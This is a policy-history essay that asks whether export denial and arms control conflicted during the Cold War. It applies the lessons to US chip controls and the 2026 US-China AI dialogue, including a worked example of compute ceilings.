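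But these examples concern the American lead rather than export denial. The early proposals would have frozen an advantage that came from America's head start in nuclear weapons. The United States would probably have led in electronics in the 1970s even without CoCom, so export denial can explain only part of any Soviet reaction.

Soviet records also point to other causes of the build-up. Podvig describes a dispute among Soviet leaders in the late 1960s and early 1970s, known as the "small civil war", over whether to keep a force of vulnerable missiles. The leaders ended it by deciding to put multiple-warhead missiles in hardened silos, so that enough would survive an attack to retaliate. They chose three types of missile largely to satisfy the design bureaus and save money on converting silos.

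Soviet planners aimed to have 6,200–6,500 warheads on intercontinental missiles by the early 1980s and to stay at that level for the rest of the decade. American intelligence expected about 10,000 by 1988. A target that stayed the same for so long does not look like a response to each new American advance. Accurate American missiles may still have influenced the original plan, since they gave Moscow one reason to worry about whether its own missiles would survive.

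Maurer, in *Future European Contributions to Arms Control*, argues that the effect is the opposite, because competition in military technology gives rivals a reason to negotiate seriously and keep their agreements. START I offers some support. In 1983 a presidential commission endorsed new American missiles partly to persuade Moscow to limit throw weight, and in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* Maurer argues that the growing American force was part of the reason Moscow agreed to the treaty. Gorbachev's wider change of policy makes it hard to tell how much that force contributed.

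The Interim Agreement of 1972 is harder to explain as a Soviet reaction to American technology. Moscow was behind in quality when it signed, but the agreement allowed it about 50% more silos than the United States. Laird's confidence in American technology helps explain why Washington accepted the lower number. If export denial contributed to that confidence, it made the agreement easier to reach. But Laird reassured Nixon by citing the abilities of American engineers, and did not mention the technology CoCom withheld from the Soviets.

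## Did the two policies get in each other's way?

The two policies conflicted mainly over instruments for checking arms agreements. Seismometers and computers placed in the Soviet Union could help detect nuclear tests, but Washington was trying to keep advanced instruments and computers out of Soviet hands. In 1980 it withheld a monitoring station it had offered to Moscow, though in later cases it allowed the equipment to be exported.

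These cases concern limits on nuclear testing and the Washington-Moscow hotline. Strictly speaking, neither is strategic arms control. Inspectors also went abroad under the INF Treaty and START I, but the testing cases are not evidence of whether the same rules caused problems for those inspectors' equipment.

### The station at Obninsk

From 1977 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. To detect secret explosions, they agreed to exchange data from high-quality seismic stations inside their own countries, according to Ringdal (1987). In 1979 American negotiators proposed putting an American station at Obninsk, near Moscow, without waiting for agreement on a wider network.

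Moscow accepted a few months later. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine 1993) reports that by then Washington had decided it could not supply the equipment because of the technology controls it had imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both men had a stake in the subject. Van der Vink worked for a university consortium that later installed stations in the Soviet Union, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that ran a similar project.

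American records support the outline of their account. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the episode, a group of officials was examining a prototype station in March 1980 for parts that "could raise technology transfer questions". They were to consider replacing those parts with less advanced ones, and how this would affect the station's performance, the schedule and the talks. A committee of senior officials would then decide whether to withdraw an offer to lend Moscow the prototype, which was probably the Obninsk station. Its meeting was postponed from 12 March to about 3 April, and the department's historians found no minutes.

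Export controls blocked a useful station, but they did not cause the test-ban treaty to fail, because the talks had bigger problems. Brzezinski, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski) to President Carter*, described the April meeting without mentioning technology transfer. He wrote that a dispute over British stations had stalled the talks for nearly a year. Britain was offering one site on its territory, and Washington wanted it to offer four. Moscow wanted equal obligations for all three countries and refused to discuss stations further until Britain changed its position. David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the meeting that the chiefs did not think a test ban was in the national interest. The talks stopped later that year.

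Washington did lose some data. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from stations outside the country, using one type of seismic wave. Their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Stations inside the country could also pick up waves that are too weak to measure well from far away. If analysts combine Z independent methods, each with an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

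F = e^(ln K / √Z)

With three methods and K = 2, the factor falls to about 1.5, which narrows the range to 100–225 kilotons. A single station at Obninsk, far from the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, would have provided only part of this improvement.

It would not have removed the larger error either. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs more seismic energy than the rock under Kazakhstan, so formulas based on Nevada tests made Soviet explosions look too big. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965. In 1977 American analysts adopted a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990 the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit, a charge that van der Vink and Paine consider unfounded.

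They see the refusal at Obninsk as part of a strategy to avoid a test ban by calling seismic monitoring unproven while limiting the collection of data that might show it works. This may fairly describe the Reagan years, but it does not fit Carter, who wanted a complete ban. The controls of January 1980 are enough to explain the earlier refusal.

### Fax machines for the hotline

Reagan proposed in May 1983 to add fax machines to the hotline, the emergency link that the two governments had set up in 1963. Members of the SALT delegations had negotiated its previous upgrade in 1971, although the link did not limit any weapons. Negotiators reached agreement on 17 July 1984, while Moscow was refusing to take part in nuclear arms talks. According to the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library (1984), Reagan credited the advice of several senators when he announced the agreement. One was the late Henry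 Jackson, who had also led the effort to restrict Soviet trade.

The text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, lists what Washington would send to Moscow at Soviet expense:

- fax machines of the same make and model as those at the American end
- microprocessor-based devices to encrypt the faxes
- floppy disk drives for those devices
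- terminals on which the operators could type messages to each other
- spare parts

The encryption devices combined each fax with random data from a floppy disk. The United States would supply this data for both ends until the Soviet Union could produce its own.

A year later, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-85* (1985) authorised the secretary of defense to provide whatever equipment and services were needed to upgrade or maintain the Soviet end of the hotline. The secretary could use any available Pentagon money to buy the equipment but had to charge Moscow the full cost. The fax link began operating in 1986.

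CoCom was refusing exceptions for Soviet buyers throughout this period, but neither the agreement nor the act mentions CoCom or export licences. The act authorised the Pentagon to supply the equipment but did not expressly waive any export rule. The equipment may have fallen below the most advanced category, to which "no exceptions" applied, or officials may have exempted it. The texts also don't explain why the act came almost 13 months after the agreement, so there is no basis for blaming export controls for the delay.

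The terms of the sale kept the risk low in any case. The fax machines had to meet an international standard, so their technology was hardly secret. The encryption was more sensitive, but its security depended mainly on keeping the random data secret, so the devices probably revealed little about American codes. Moscow was also buying finished machines rather than the know-how to make them, a distinction the Bucy report had recommended drawing in 1976.

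### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

On 28 May 1986 the NRDC agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and three around the American site in Nevada. The government had declined to take such a step in 1980. The stations were meant to show that verification need not be an obstacle to a test ban.

The partners had about a month to begin. Cochran (1987) recalls in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained its export licence in "a little more than a week". The first station opened on 9 July with seismometers and portable digital recorders, mostly on loan from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California.

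Scripps then bought more than $600,000 worth of better equipment, including seismometers for deep boreholes. Each Soviet station also received a PDP 11/73 computer to record the data. Cochran does not discuss CoCom, mention any conditions on the licence, or say whether the licence covered this second set of equipment.

The licence came quickly even though Richard Perle, whose Pentagon office was known for its strict line on technology exports, publicly criticised the project. But the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) also acknowledges "quiet encouragement and assistance" from inside the executive branch. This support may explain the speed, although the report does not link the two.

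The Reagan administration obstructed the project through visas instead. It barred visiting Soviet seismologists from the proposed Nevada stations unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the American government's preferred method of measuring explosions, which uses a cable buried close to the explosion that the shock wave crushes. The Soviet government refused to let them attend, so their visas limited them to seven days in the country, and they had to choose the Nevada sites from California, using slides, rock samples and maps.

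Moscow also imposed restrictions. It insisted that the Kazakh stations shut down around each Soviet test, and a military official flew in to seal the instruments. Because the American team had trouble getting back to restart them, the stations were not operating about half the time in the first weeks after Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. The project thus lost more data to secrecy about weapons tests than to American export controls.

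Washington sometimes opposed monitoring stations in the Soviet Union for reasons other than export controls. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations there. Moscow seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan. It later told a House committee that comparing data from such stations with CORRTEX results "would serve no practical purpose". Yet the administration was eager to use CORRTEX, which also required American equipment at Soviet test sites.

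The private project became an official joint programme in April 1988, and Congress paid for the American share through the budget of a Pentagon research agency, according to *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (Cochran, 1990). By September 1988 one of its stations was operating at Obninsk, where the United States had backed out eight years earlier. The verification rules negotiated for the 1974 treaty named Obninsk, Arti and Novosibirsk as stations the United States would use to measure Soviet tests. Cochran estimated that the new data could reduce the uncertainty to about 15%.

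### Soviet complaints

Soviet officials objected to American export controls. In May 1984 the deputy trade minister, Vladimir Sushkov, met American officials in New York and Washington. He wanted American companies to develop offshore oil fields, but only if they supplied all the equipment. Moscow would not accept companies that withheld some items because of "licensing problems". Records of the talks are in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Trade* folder on the Soviet Union.

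Sushkov also asked whether Washington was waging "economic warfare" by refusing to convene a joint trade commission. Clarence Brown, the deputy secretary of commerce, replied that the commission was not meeting because of Soviet behaviour in Afghanistan. Briefing notes for the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, listed the treatment of the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov as another obstacle to better relations. Arms control came up in a paragraph that the State Department wanted Brown to include in a speech. The paragraph expressed regret that Moscow was staying away from the nuclear talks and described this, along with the Soviet boycott of the Olympics, as a sign of "self-isolation".

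These records come from trade meetings, where complaints about trade are expected, so they do not show whether Soviet negotiators also raised CoCom in arms talks or at summits. If they did, it did not stop Gorbachev from signing the INF Treaty. In 1990 a Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that after Washington declined to join Moscow's halt in nuclear testing, Soviet negotiators became anxious "not to offend" the Reagan and Bush administrations, because they wanted agreements on strategic nuclear weapons and conventional forces in Europe. This may explain why, since a government that played down a test ban for the sake of those agreements would probably not have held them up over computer sales. However, this is one official's recollection, and it concerns nuclear testing rather than trade.

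### Allied complaints

French officials came closest to saying that the two policies clashed when they told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom was inconsistent with détente. They also thought a joint allied embargo against the Soviet Union was politically counterproductive. But none of the officials interviewed for *Multilateral Export Control Policy* questioned the need to control weapons exports, and most of their criticism concerned dual-use goods. They wanted CoCom to set general guidelines and let each government decide on individual sales.

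Many of the officials' complaints were commercial. They suspected Washington of delaying re-export licences to help American firms, and they thought CoCom members blocked one another's sales until they had a competing product. The officials said any French government, left or right, would want to protect export jobs and stay on good terms with communist countries. France therefore had reasons unrelated to arms treaties for resenting the embargo.

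West German officials found American policy inconsistent in other ways. Carter's reversal over the TASS computer bewildered them, and they objected to linking re-export licences to human rights in the Soviet Union. The West German and French governments also worried that CoCom would start to favour China. The French thought this would make a mockery of the security interests that CoCom was supposed to protect. The allies were bothered mostly by inconsistency within export policy itself.

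### How exemptions limited the conflict

When export controls keep out verification equipment, they make an arms agreement harder to check and so less valuable, which makes the two policies more like substitutes. In these cases the effect was weak because so little equipment was involved. Even Scripps's second set of equipment was worth only a tiny fraction of the exports to the Soviet Union that the Commerce Department approved in the late 1980s. Letting a few instruments through did little to weaken export denial, even if some of them were advanced.

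Officials could reduce the risk further by replacing sensitive parts, as the reviewers considered doing in 1980, or by supplying standard finished machines, as they did for the hotline. American scientists at the Kazakh stations could also see how their hosts used the equipment. But an exemption still needed support in Washington. In early 1980 Carter's staff worried that even giving seismic equipment to Britain might look inconsistent with the tough line on Afghanistan, and an exemption for Moscow would have been much harder to defend.

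## Is the United States already pursuing both policies with China?

The United States is restricting China's access to AI chips and talking to it about the risks of AI, but the two countries have not yet signed anything like the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. The talks have produced channels of communication and statements of principle but no limit on compute, and the agenda that American officials have published does not include one. This is closer to 1963 than to 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements. In 1963 they set up the hotline while CoCom's export controls were in full operation and no treaty limited strategic weapons.

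### The chip controls since October 2022

The Commerce Department introduced the current chip controls on 7 October 2022, requiring licences for exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The American chip designer Nvidia responded with slower versions that fell just under the limits, and in October 2023 the department tightened the rules to cover those too. Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms make some of the most important chip-making machines, adopted their own restrictions in 2023 through national rules, without a joint committee like CoCom.

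The United States then both loosened and tightened its chip export controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped it in May. In April 2025 Trump's officials halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits, but in July they agreed to let sales resume. That December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

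In 2026 Washington also applied export controls to AI models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that on 12 June the government ordered the American developer Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, Fable and Mythos. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in July it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

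A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. In the latest tightening of export controls, the Commerce Department moved on 16 November 2026 to restrict this too, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). CoCom seldom faced this problem with machine tools, because a Soviet factory could not operate them remotely.

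### What China may buy and what it receives

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy, and only with a licence. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Each could order up to 75,000 chips, so the licences would allow roughly 750,000 in all.

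A US trade official said in July that very few of the chips had arrived in China and Hong Kong, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. Bessent gave a different explanation in November, saying that Chinese buyers had placed few orders because they were trying to develop their own chips. He thought they were probably many years behind.

Both explanations may be right, since a government that wants a domestic chip industry has a reason to keep foreign chips out. In that case, Beijing is doing more than Washington to limit legal imports of the H200, while American controls still determine whether China can get anything better. Soviet buyers in the 1970s, by contrast, generally wanted more Western computers than CoCom would approve. As long as China blocks the H200, offering more of them would give American negotiators little leverage. Better chips or renewed remote access would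 probably be worth more to Beijing.

### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. MacCarthy and Schonander call this a mismatch. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted from AI risks into politics and trade. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said that at the meeting its delegation objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

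The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw them mostly as a way to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States saw them as a matter of national security and technology governance.

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the autumn summits of 2026, Asia Society described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It was much weaker than an arms agreement because, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, the governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but neither made its restraint depend on the other's. Under SALT I, by contrast, each superpower accepted limits in return for limits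 on the other.

The Geneva channel ended with the change of American administration in 2025. Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026 but signed nothing on AI. A few days later the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that they had agreed to hold a government dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the two countries would work out a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Chip controls had not come up, the US trade representative said afterwards, according to Stan.

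### The Washington summit

Officials held the first session of the new AI dialogue in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. It took place during a round of trade consultations, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The same round covered tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce. Having the same negotiators discuss AI safety and trade made it easier to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other, but neither government has announced such a bargain.

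At the summit, which ended on 25 September, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another meeting due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people compared the channel to a Cold War "red telephone", but the governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using it. Almost two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

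The governments also promised a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. The report also lists results on tariffs, coal, rare earths and fentanyl, but none on chips.

Trump did not want the summit to go further on AI. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him on the morning of 24 September as wanting to leave the subject "exactly where it is", which he said was China's position too. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he has also said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies.

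### November 2026

The chip controls tightened in the same week that the leaders next met.

| Date in 2026 | Chip controls | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| September, before the summit | Chinese customs still blocks licensed H200s | Officials hold the first session of the AI dialogue |
| 23–25 September | The published results include nothing on chips | Trump and Xi agree on further dialogue and an incident channel |
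| 10 November | No change | Bessent sets out what the dialogue should cover |
| 16 November | Commerce Department announces tighter controls, including on remote access | Leaders' meeting three days away |
| 19 November | The leaders offer no breakthrough on chip controls | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 20 November | Bessent says the H200 remains the ceiling for sales to China | Bessent describes an understanding on military AI |

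Bessent set out the American agenda in a New York speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. He also wanted each government to be able to warn the other directly about serious incidents. These measures concern how developers and governments handle AI models and would not restrict how much compute either country can use.

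After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he spoke out against strong AI regulation and said he would not allow it.

Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear. Bessent first referred to "any military decisions", then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a single target, while the second could let the drone choose alone as long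 as a person had ordered the operation. Bessent mentioned other safeguards but no means of verification, and either government would find it hard to check whether a human had made a decision inside the other's command system.

It is unclear whether officials held the separate session of the dialogue planned for November. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November, and the AsiaOne and BigGo Finance reports on the leaders' discussions in Shenzhen don't mention it. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would "advance" the dialogue, so the governments may have treated the leaders' meeting as the next step. Alternatively, officials may have met without publicity. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

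### How each government connects chips and talks

American officials present the chip controls and the AI talks as separate. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military use, because keeping a human involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he welcomed the limits on remote access. He said that attackers were already using dangerous Chinese models and that the best defence against them was for American companies to keep their technological lead. He did not suggest that the controls would help secure an agreement or that an agreement would let Washington relax them. MacCarthy and Schonander also recommend keeping export controls out of the AI talks.

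Washington is still willing to negotiate over chips. When it agreed to resume H20 sales in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. Washington traded access to chips for access to minerals, not for limits on Chinese AI. In November 2026 Bessent credited Trump's "very firm line" for keeping the ceiling at the H200. He played down his differences with Lutnick over chip restrictions and said everyone in the administration was committed to Trump's instructions. The ceiling could therefore move again if Trump changed his mind, whatever happened in the AI talks.

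China has objected to the controls from the start. Its officials say Washington stretches the idea of national security and uses trade rules to hold back Chinese technology. Xi criticised protectionism in a speech in Shenzhen the day before he met Trump. Yet Beijing has not made lifting the controls a condition for talking about AI. It agreed to the incident channel in September with the controls in place, and Xi went ahead with the November meeting three days after Washington tightened them. *China, US agree on $30 billion tariff reduction and AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry called in September for more exchanges and for the two countries to work towards consensus as the technology advances.

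As with the INF Treaty in 1987, tight controls have not prevented an agreement. But the agreements so far require very little of Beijing. A communication channel does not restrict China's AI industry, and a promise to keep humans in charge of major operations may not change what Chinese commanders do. Beijing could accept both and still refuse a compute limit while the United States withholds better chips. Its conduct in 2026 shows that chip controls do not rule out talks, but is much weaker evidence of whether they would make a compute limit harder to reach.

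Trump currently seems a bigger obstacle to such a limit than the chip controls. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, called on the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. But Xi's appeal was general and committed China to nothing. Trump said in September that Beijing also wanted to leave things as they were. If he was right, Xi might not want binding limits even if an American president did.

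## What differs when the chips denied are also the thing to be limited?

Chip controls and a compute limit would both act on the stock of AI chips that a country can use. During the Cold War, CoCom embargoed computers and machine tools, while the strategic arms treaties limited finished weapons and their launchers. Closing CoCom on the day Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I would not have changed the number of Soviet silos by the next day, whereas China could have much more compute within months if Washington dropped its chip controls and Beijing let the chips in.

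Chip controls therefore already work as a one-sided ceiling on Chinese compute. The ceiling is rough because Chinese firms also make their own chips, smuggle foreign ones and rent computing power abroad. But the licences for Nvidia's H200 already set a numerical limit, allowing each approved company to order up to 75,000 chips. A treaty that set a total for China would replace a figure that American officials now choose alone.

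The nearest Cold War parallel is fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium in nuclear warheads. CoCom's atomic energy list covered sources of it, and from 1956 Washington also proposed that both superpowers stop producing it for weapons, which would have roughly capped their stocks. Moscow had much less of it, though by 1964 the embargo probably had little to do with the gap, since the Soviet Union made its own material. According to a history of the Johnson years by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Moscow rejected the idea again that year because it might reveal the size of Soviet stocks and endanger Soviet security.

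### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without chip controls the United States would have 100 units of compute and China 80, and that with controls they would have 100 and 20. The table shows what each country would give up under several possible agreements.

| Starting point | Agreement | US ends with | China ends with | US gives up | China gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
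| No controls (100 and 80) | Equal ceiling of 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Controls (100 and 20) | Equal ceiling of 50, controls stay | 50 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Controls (100 and 20) | Each country cuts by half | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Controls (100 and 20) | Equal ceiling of 50, with sales allowed up to it | 50 | 50 | 50 | Nothing now; it gains 30 |

An equal ceiling of 50 units would require both countries to give up compute if there were no export controls, but with controls in place, the United States would give up 50 units and China none. Washington might well refuse, because the controls already hold China to 20 units without any cut in American compute. In return for the cut, it would gain only a Chinese promise not to grow past 50.

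A proportional cut suits the United States better because it preserves the American lead of five to one. China would have good reason to refuse, because the treaty would commit it to staying behind, whereas now it is behind only as long as the controls work.

The same numbers show why the two policies tend to be substitutes here. With no ceiling, denial takes 60 units from China, reducing its compute from 80 to 20. With an equal ceiling of 50, denial takes only 30, because the ceiling would have held China to 50 anyway. The ceiling, for its part, takes 30 units from China without denial and none with it. Measured by Chinese compute, each policy is worth 30 units less when the other is in place. The 50 units that the United States gives up do not change this result, since it gives them up either way. For an equal ceiling of C, what denial adds is

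min(80, C) − min(20, C)

This comes to 60 for a ceiling of 80 or more, 30 for a ceiling of 50, and zero for a ceiling of 20 or less, so denial can achieve less under a stricter ceiling. A cap on missile launchers did not reduce what CoCom's export controls could achieve in this way.

But the calculation covers only the security channel, and denial might still help bring about an agreement. In the last row of the table, Washington offers to sell China the 30 units that would bring it to the ceiling of 50. Beijing gets more compute immediately and promises in return to stop there. Washington gets a limit that also covers the chips China makes for itself, which export controls cannot reach directly. During the Cold War, Washington could offer Moscow computers or trade, but it would never have sold the Soviet Union missiles up to the SALT ceiling.

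A US administration that mainly worried about losing its lead would prefer 100 against 20 to this bargain's 50 each, but one that mainly worried about what either country might build with unlimited compute could prefer the bargain. The two governments might also settle on unequal ceilings, such as 60 and 40.

The controls would remain under such a bargain, but they would start to apply at 50 units instead of 20, and Washington could stop selling if it caught China cheating. Beijing would worry about that power, because it would depend on foreign suppliers for 30 of its 50 units. Carter halted technology licences in January 1980 over Afghanistan, and a future president could likewise halt chip sales over Taiwan. The offer would also have to include chips that Beijing wants more than the H200.

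Washington could use some of the same records for export denial and arms control. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, argue that CoCom often failed because its members could not track equipment after it left the factory. They favour a registry of where exported AI chips are. Inspectors could also use such a registry to check a compute limit, whereas the satellites used to count Soviet silos were no help in tracing machine tools. But Beijing might object for the reason Moscow gave in 1964. An honest count would include smuggled chips and could expose the people who supplied them. Lind and Mastanduno cite a press report that smugglers had brought in $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips during Trump's second term.

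Because chip export controls and a compute limit both act on chips, the same technical changes would also weaken both. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI developers increasingly make progress through more efficient methods and rely less on raw computing power. More efficient methods let China do more with the chips it has, which weakens denial, and let every country do more under a ceiling, which weakens the limit. In the Cold War, by contrast, better missile guidance weakened the launcher caps but raised the value of withholding guidance technology, so denial could partly make up for the weaker caps.

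### Did SALT I depend on parity?

The example suggests that rivals can more easily agree on a limit if they start with similar capabilities. The record of the 1960s mostly supports this. In January 1964 Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the numbers and characteristics of strategic nuclear delivery vehicles. Moscow complained about the inspections, but the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the Soviets were also unwilling to accept measures that preserved American superiority.

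The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that each superpower keep a small and comparable number of missiles, perhaps fewer than 100, until general disarmament was complete. Washington opposed this largely because it would have had to give up its nuclear superiority and its foreign bases at the outset. Johnson's freeze resembled the proportional cut in the example, Gromyko's plan resembled the equal ceiling, and each government rejected the one that suited the other.

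The gap was still an obstacle in early 1967, when Gromyko accused the Americans of using stability as an excuse to preserve the existing situation. The following month Washington assured Moscow that it did not want "to freeze an advantage to one or the other side". But Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, still expected Moscow to accept being behind, according to *First Steps toward SALT, 1966–1969*, a book chapter on their failure to start talks. They thought an arms race would strain the Soviet economy too much. American officials who expect a shortage of chips to push Beijing into accepting a low ceiling would be making a similar assumption.

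Moscow agreed to talks in mid-1968. In *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, a broadcast for the American network ABC, Downs (1968) linked this change of mind to a Soviet belief that the country had caught up with the United States. That was a journalist's inference, but it fits what Soviet officials had been saying. Sokov likewise counts rough equality among the ideas on which the two governments based the arms control of the 1970s.

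But the equality of 1972 was very rough. The Soviet Union had about 50% more missile silos. The United States led in warheads and long-range bombers, according to *SALT 1*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. It was also the only country with multiple-warhead missiles. Sokov writes that leaving them out of the agreement required a Soviet concession.

SALT I also shows that one government can sign a limit that barely constrains the other. The United States had not added to its strategic missiles since 1967, and Aerospace Corporation (2021) notes that it had no land-based intercontinental missiles under construction when the agreement was signed. The cap on silos therefore stopped a rapid Soviet build-up without changing current American plans. The submarine ceilings let both countries add launch tubes if they retired older launchers. The Arms Control Association's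 *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the starting levels as 656 American and 740 Soviet tubes, 54 and 210 below the ceilings.

Moscow accepted the cap on silos in return for a treaty limiting missile defences. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, explain that Soviet negotiators wanted to limit only missile defences, where the American programme was much more capable on paper. Nixon and Kissinger refused to sign such a treaty unless Moscow also agreed to start no new missile silos. Each superpower led, or was likely to lead, in something the other wanted to restrain.

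A compute limit would offer fewer exchanges of this kind, because it covers one main quantity and the United States leads in it. China's best bargaining assets, such as its rare earth minerals, lie outside AI. Nixon believed his leverage depended on Moscow expecting the American defence programme to continue. Washington's leverage over chips would similarly depend on Beijing expecting the controls to last, and Washington has changed them often enough since 2025 to make that doubtful.

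The superpowers could reach some agreements without parity. In 1963 they set up the hotline, banned nuclear tests above ground, and supported a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, which Washington had no plans to do. None of these measures limited the size of either arsenal. The understandings that Trump and Xi reached in 2026 do not limit compute either, so they offer little evidence about whether the United States and China could agree on a ceiling while one of them is far ahead.

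SALT I also does not prove that parity was necessary for limits on arsenals, because by 1967 Washington was also willing to rely on its own intelligence to check an agreement, which removed the Soviet objection to inspections. The SALT II talks, however, are further evidence that one-sided advantages make agreement harder. The treaty set equal ceilings, including one of 1,320 on missiles with multiple warheads, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. But Sokov reports that the negotiators were stuck for years on how to count air-launched cruise missiles, which only the United States had at the time.

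### Settling before the lead shrinks

If Washington expects its lead to shrink, it has a reason to settle before China catches up, while it still has something to offer. Suppose that Chinese factories will raise China's compute from 20 units to 70 within five years, despite the controls, while the United States stays at 100. Under a ceiling of 50, Washington can offer China 30 units today. In five years that offer will be worth nothing to Beijing, because China will be able to reach the ceiling with its own chips. China would then have to give up 20 units to comply, and would probably hold out for better terms.

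Beijing can make the same forecast. If it expects to reach 70 units on its own, it should accept a ceiling of 50 today only if having 30 extra units in the meantime is worth more than the 20 it would later give up. A shrinking lead therefore makes the leader more eager to settle, but it also makes the follower more willing to wait.

American officials faced this choice several times in the 1960s. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the American lead in fissionable material would narrow after 1965, and that a halt in production might then no longer benefit the country. In March 1967 an official named Fisher argued for a freeze, pointing out that it would leave the United States with a clear lead in intercontinental missiles. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to maintain American superiority instead. The senior officials could not agree on terms but invited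 the Soviet government to talks anyway, and it did not reply. Five years later the United States signed an agreement that left it with fewer silos than the Soviet Union.

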